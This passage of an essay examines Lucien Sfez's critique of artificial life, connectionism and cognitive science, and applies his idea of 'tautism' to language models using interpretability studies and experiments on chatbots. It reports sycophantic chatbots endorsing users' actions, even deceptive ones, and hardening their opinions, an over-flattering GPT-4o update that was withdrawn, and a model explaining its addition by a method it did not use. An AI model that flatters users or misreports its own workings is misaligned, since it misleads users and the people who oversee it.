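While working on *La Santé parfaite* (1995), Sfez came across people who wanted to create self-organising beings inside a computer. *Une nouvelle idée du sacré* (Sfez, 2005) describes his October 1992 interview with one of them, Christopher Langton of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Langton's electronic creatures lived in herds, had a sex, mated, ate electronic food, fell ill and died. Langton called them "our successors" and their makers gods, and offered to make immortal ones. He expected self-organised machines within ten years,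 and wanted to settle in advance whether people would have the right to kill them and how to punish them for crimes.

Sfez treats artificial life as the last stage of a utopia of purification. The Human Genome Project would clean up the body, and Biosphere II, a sealed glass habitat in the Arizona desert, would show how to clean up the planet. Artificial life would dispense with bodies. He concludes that it deprives humans of their minds as well, because "we" are now only electronic robots. This does not follow, because although Langton's creatures might replace people or live alongside them, making such creatures would not turn their makers into robots.

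The example of the bacterium allows a more precise objection. When one of Langton's creatures eats, the program raises a number that represents the creature's energy, but the meal does nothing to maintain the memory chips or the power supply. Varela and Maturana had helped simulate a minimal autopoietic system in 1974, but they used the simulation to illustrate their theory, whereas Langton took his creatures for a new form of life.

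### Connectionism as expressive AI

Sfez grouped connectionism, a kind of artificial intelligence, with living things. He titled his section on it "Connectionism, or expressive artificial intelligence". A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and it learns by adjusting these strengths, called weights.

A single unit with two inputs can learn the meaning of "or". It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and fires if the total reaches 1. Both weights start at 0. A trainer turns on only the first input, and the unit should fire. The total is 0, so it stays silent, and the learning rule raises the first weight by 0.5. The same happens with the second input. When both are on, the total is 1 and the unit correctly fires. In the next round, each input alone gives only 0.5, so the rule raises both weights to 1. The unit then answers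 every case correctly, although nobody has given it a rule for "or".

No single unit can learn "one or the other but not both". If each input is strong enough to fire the unit alone, the two together are too. The network needs an extra unit in between, which fires only when both inputs are on and then stops the output unit from firing. If the units' outputs vary smoothly, a method called backpropagation can find suitable weights for such layers. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, two years before Sfez's book.

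Sfez's definitions suggest why he called this expressive. In the Logic Theorist, the early theorem-proving program, rules operate on symbols that each have a definite place. In a large network, knowledge is spread over many connections, and each unit's contribution depends on the rest. That resembles parties communicating from inside a whole. But the trainer who taught the unit "or" already knew the right answers. Like Wiener's automatic pilot, the network corrected itself towards a goal that somebody else had set.

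### What language models represent

A language model is a very large network of this kind. Engineers break human-written text into words and fragments of words, and train the network to predict each piece from those before it. If it gives the correct next piece a probability of 0.25, the error is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits; at 0.5, it would be 1 bit. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the correct piece's probability. After a vast number of such adjustments, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, human judgements and tasks with checkable results.

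Sfez did not write about these systems, but one can apply his scheme to them. The network adjusts itself, as connectionism requires, but it does not produce itself, because people supply the chips, the electricity, the text and the goal. In ordinary use its weights stay fixed, so a conversation changes its activity but not its connections.

Something like a symbol can be found inside a neural network, which suggests that Sfez's division between representative and expressive AI is not a division between kinds of machine. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity associated with Texas, a word that the sentence did not contain. When they replaced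 this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the pattern stood for a state and that the answer depended on it.

This is representation by any ordinary standard. It even goes some way towards meeting a definition of intelligence, quoted by Vidales, that the classical AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in 1969. Their definition requires an adequate model of the world, which they expected to write in formal logic. In Claude, training produced the pattern for Texas, and researchers identified it afterwards. Sfez's line can therefore still separate representations that people designed from those that arose through learning, but it no longer separates machines that represent things from machines that do not.

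The evidence from Lindsey and colleagues is limited. They studied a simplified copy of the network, then checked their findings on the original, and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried.

Another of their results is relevant to Sfez's fear that people take representation for expression. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it produced an explanation of the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation matched those in the text people had written, though it could be mistaken for an account of what had just happened inside the model.

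Some such reports do reflect a model's internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

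## Cognitive science and the computer as a second self

When Claude explained its addition as carrying the 1, it described its own workings in terms borrowed from people. Sfez worried, conversely, that people had begun to describe their minds in terms borrowed from the computer, and that cognitive science gave this habit scientific authority.

Pech Salvador quotes and summarises Sfez's argument. In this argument, people build computers and devise the schemes they run on. Cognitive scientists then take the computer as their model of the brain. They forget that people invented the schemes, so finding them in the brain looks like a discovery about nature. Finally, people measure themselves against the machine and credit it with a perfection they cannot reach. In *Les futurs de la communication*, an undated lecture that cites books from 1998 and mentions the panic over the year-2000 bug, Sfez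 says that machines end up doing perfectly what a person does clumsily, as if the person were a bad copy of the machine.

Sfez calls cognitive science a "tautist science of tautism". He considers it tautist because it repeats people's own schemes back to them as knowledge. It also becomes "the thought of all thought", so nobody can criticise it from outside. He considers it a science *of* tautism because it describes the mind of the Frankenstein society, a mind that works like its own product.

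The comparison with religion follows from this forgetting and recalls Feuerbach's account of God. Sfez adds that the spread of simulation prefigures a "second theology". Pech Salvador goes further than the passages she quotes, writing that computational thought has become our only god.

### Testing the argument

A model's origin does not show that it is false. People built pumps long before anyone described the heart as one, and the heart does pump blood. Sfez's argument needs the stronger claim that cognitive scientists can find only what they have put into their models. That would be true if they counted every result as a confirmation, but they use their programs to make predictions about people, and some of these predictions fail.

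In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. A sensible program would go through the list and stop at a match. It would check only about half the list on average before a "yes" but all of it before a "no", so each extra digit should delay "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. But each digit added about 38 milliseconds to both, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list even after finding the match. Other psychologists later showed that checking all the digits at once could produce similar times.

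*The Second Self* (Turkle, 1984) compares two programs that decide whether a table holds more black or white marbles. The first counts each colour and compares the totals. The second removes one marble of each colour at a time until only one colour remains. With five black marbles and three white, it removes three pairs and leaves two black. Both programs give the right answer, but the second is a better model of children's minds because small children can answer before they learn to count.

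The circle Sfez describes appears when the public takes up such theories. Turkle's example is the psychologist Donald Norman's account of slips, versions of which ran in *Psychology Today* and *Reader's Digest*. Someone pours ketchup into their coffee instead of cream. Freud would have looked for a hidden wish, but Norman suggested that one of many mental subprograms had retained "ketchup" from earlier in the meal. Readers recognise the overloaded computer because it sounds like a confused person. They then conclude that they make slips because they are computers, and take the way they make slips as proof of this. Turkle says this is circular as a formal argument but describes well how people come to adopt a point of view.

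Debetto and Saldanha cite a different objection from the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto, who wrote more than a decade before Sfez. He argued that machines do not conceive themselves, whereas the people who create them have a culture, a history, intentions and needs. His objection is more useful to a critic of cognitivism than the charge of circularity, because it identifies what a model of the mind may have left out.

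### Turkle's children and students

Turkle, a sociologist of science, joined MIT in 1976 and spent six years studying people who used computers. She interviewed more than 400 of them, about half of them children, and watched them in classrooms, clubs and laboratories. She chose groups to whom computers mattered more than to most people, so her cases show how people can respond to computers but not how common those responses are. She set aside the question of whether the mind is a program. Sfez can therefore use her book as evidence of how people see themselves, but not as evidence against cognitive science.

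In the lecture, Sfez singles out three of the young people Turkle describes. He says that one of them, Deborah, puts her personality in order through the computer. She was 11 when her school introduced programming, and Turkle interviewed her two years later. Deborah had been unhappy and dependent on others, and had started drinking and smoking. The computer drew lines by moving a pointer called a turtle, and the freedom frightened her until she made a rule that the turtle could only turn right, by 30 degrees at a time. Three turns make a right angle, four make the corner of an equilateral triangle, and eleven equal a 30-degree turn to the left. With this rule she drew flowers, rabbits and stars. Later she set rules for herself, such as no candy for lunch and no cigarettes.

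In Sfez's summary, Georges sees the mind as a program and depression as a bug, so a person only has to debug to feel better. Turkle heard similar language from adults at MIT, one of whom called psychotherapy "debugging". She notes its assumption that emotional problems are errors people can simply remove.

Carla, a fifth grader from a poor and strictly Catholic family, told Turkle that her mother had programmed her. Her life was so full of rules that she called her first program CLOTHES, after the order in which she had to wear her clothes. But she drew a hopeful conclusion, which Sfez also mentions: "Once you know how, you can change the program."

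He concludes from such cases that the computer comes between the "I" and the "me" and connects parts of the self that are often in conflict. He calls it an ideal parent that educates, corrects and plays but does not scold.

Turkle's other cases support Sfez's argument less well. Bruce, who used the same kind of computer as Deborah, wrote messy programs on purpose and decided that being human meant being emotional, unpredictable and imperfect. He hated the idea of a computer with feelings and compared it to Frankenstein. Frank, a devout Catholic studying computer science at MIT, thought of the brain as hardware and the soul as its programmer, so he could hold a computational view of the mind and still believe in God. Even Mark, a student who insisted that he had no self, only many simple processors, kept bringing a self back into his explanations. Turkle concludes that computers evoke ideas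 about the mind but do not determine them.

Sfez leaves out the end of Deborah's story. She gave up the computer, partly because it had become hard to get time on it and partly because she feared relying on it as she had once relied on her teachers. "You get so used to it that it's always there," she said.

### Forecasts of an idle user

In the lecture, Sfez imagines someone who does not notice such a danger. In the near future he describes, a car drives its owner through the city at a steady 45 kilometres an hour, and the owner no longer knows the streets. Machines keep addresses, appointments and bibliographies, answer the telephone and correct mistakes. People dream, play games and perhaps think up new communication machines, while other machines do the engineering. Sfez recalls Plato's warning that writing would replace living memory with dead memory, but admits that teachers today would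 be delighted if people read.

These users fear only a breakdown. When Sfez began his American research on theories of communication, the organisation theorist Martin Landau told him that the Boeing 747 was so reliable because each of its four engines had its own independent control system. Sfez thought this a strange answer, but came to see a breakdown as a kind of death for people who exist socially through their machines. In the introduction to the 2005 edition of her book, Turkle quotes a woman who said "I thought I had lost my mind" about the crash of her electronic organiser.

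Sfez also forecasts a device that records which books, discs and films a person chooses, calculates what they will probably choose next, and puts it on their screen. The device seems to reveal their own desires to them, but Sfez fears that it will enclose them in personal choices that become stereotyped through repetition. His description fits recommendation systems well, though most people had not yet used one when he wrote it.

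His claim that the computer takes over the work of the unconscious is much weaker. In Freud's theory, dreams condense several ideas into one, displace feelings from one object to another, and turn thoughts into images. Sfez points out that software also compresses material, moves it, and represents it with icons. But these similar operations serve different purposes, since dreams, for Freud, disguise wishes the dreamer cannot accept, while icons help users find files.

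Sfez offered all this as a possible future and compared himself with Jules Verne, "with less talent". Some of it is openly ironic, including a prediction that people will talk to minerals. The forecasts about taste and memory are serious enough to test, although applying them to chatbots goes beyond what he said.

### The parent that does not scold

The evidence on recommendation systems is more favorable than Sfez's view of the machines. For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy. However, the experiments were short, and Sfez was thinking of tastes that become fixed over years.

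Chatbots come closer to his ideal parent, because they can tell users that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They did so even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the figure may no longer hold.

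The same researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version were surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to a version that did not flatter. They also trusted the chatbot more and were readier to use it again. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not check whether participants later apologised. But mistaking one's own opinion, repeated back by a chatbot, for advice is very close to what Sfez meant by tautism.

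Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants regarded the chatbot that repeated their own opinions as unbiased, and one that challenged them as highly biased.

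Two of the results count against Sfez. The chatbots that disagreed with people made their opinions less extreme and less certain, so a machine can also open the circle. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had already shown this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

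Rathje and colleagues also found that flattery led people to rate themselves more highly for qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Sfez says in the lecture that users feel powerful with the machine's own power. For flattering chatbots, this seems a better guess than his prediction, elsewhere in the lecture, that users would feel useless beside their machines.

### What people keep when AI does the work

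The forecast about memory has some direct support. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three groups, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, but the difference was very large.

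Forgetting an essay may not matter if the writer has learned something from it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one. On a subsequent exam without help, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had one.

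Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer. They did 127 per cent better during practice, and about as well in the exam as the students without AI. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the damage depended on how the model helped. Sfez's lecture does not allow for this difference, because he treats handing any work to a machine as a step towards idleness.

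Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found the same difference among people using the same assistant. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Within the AI group, developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. The researchers did not assign developers to these habits, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions.

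A well-designed tutor can even do better than a good class. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they did not measure how much students remembered months later. Still, these students worked harder with a machine than without one, unlike the idle user Sfez describes.

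### Interpretation and what it requires

Interpretation, Sfez's remedy for tautism, draws on philosophical hermeneutics. As Pech Salvador explains this theory, a reader proposes a meaning by starting from the speaker's intention and adding their own judgement. She complains that Sfez, "like every good metaphysician", leaves out what this requires. Sierra raises a related doubt when he asks in passing whether Sfez's self-critical exchange between people can work without a theory of the subject. Interpretation needs someone to do it, but Sfez has described people who have lent their faculties to a machine.

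It is hard even to start from the speaker's intention when interpreting a chatbot's answer, because the answer depends on texts that people wrote, the developers' choices in training and the user's own question. Users can still ask why chatbots are so agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The flattery came from the company's decision about what to reward, and partly from users whose feedback had rewarded it.

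The experiments suggest some of what is missing from Sfez's account. Interpreters need enough knowledge to judge an answer, and the Turkish students who let the chatbot solve their problems learned less. Interpreters also need a second source that does not share the first one's mistakes, as Landau argued with the example of the 747. Asking the same chatbot whether it was right is like fitting one control system to all four engines. Finally, they need to be willing to listen to disagreement, which may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the people in Rathje's experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and thought the other one was biased.
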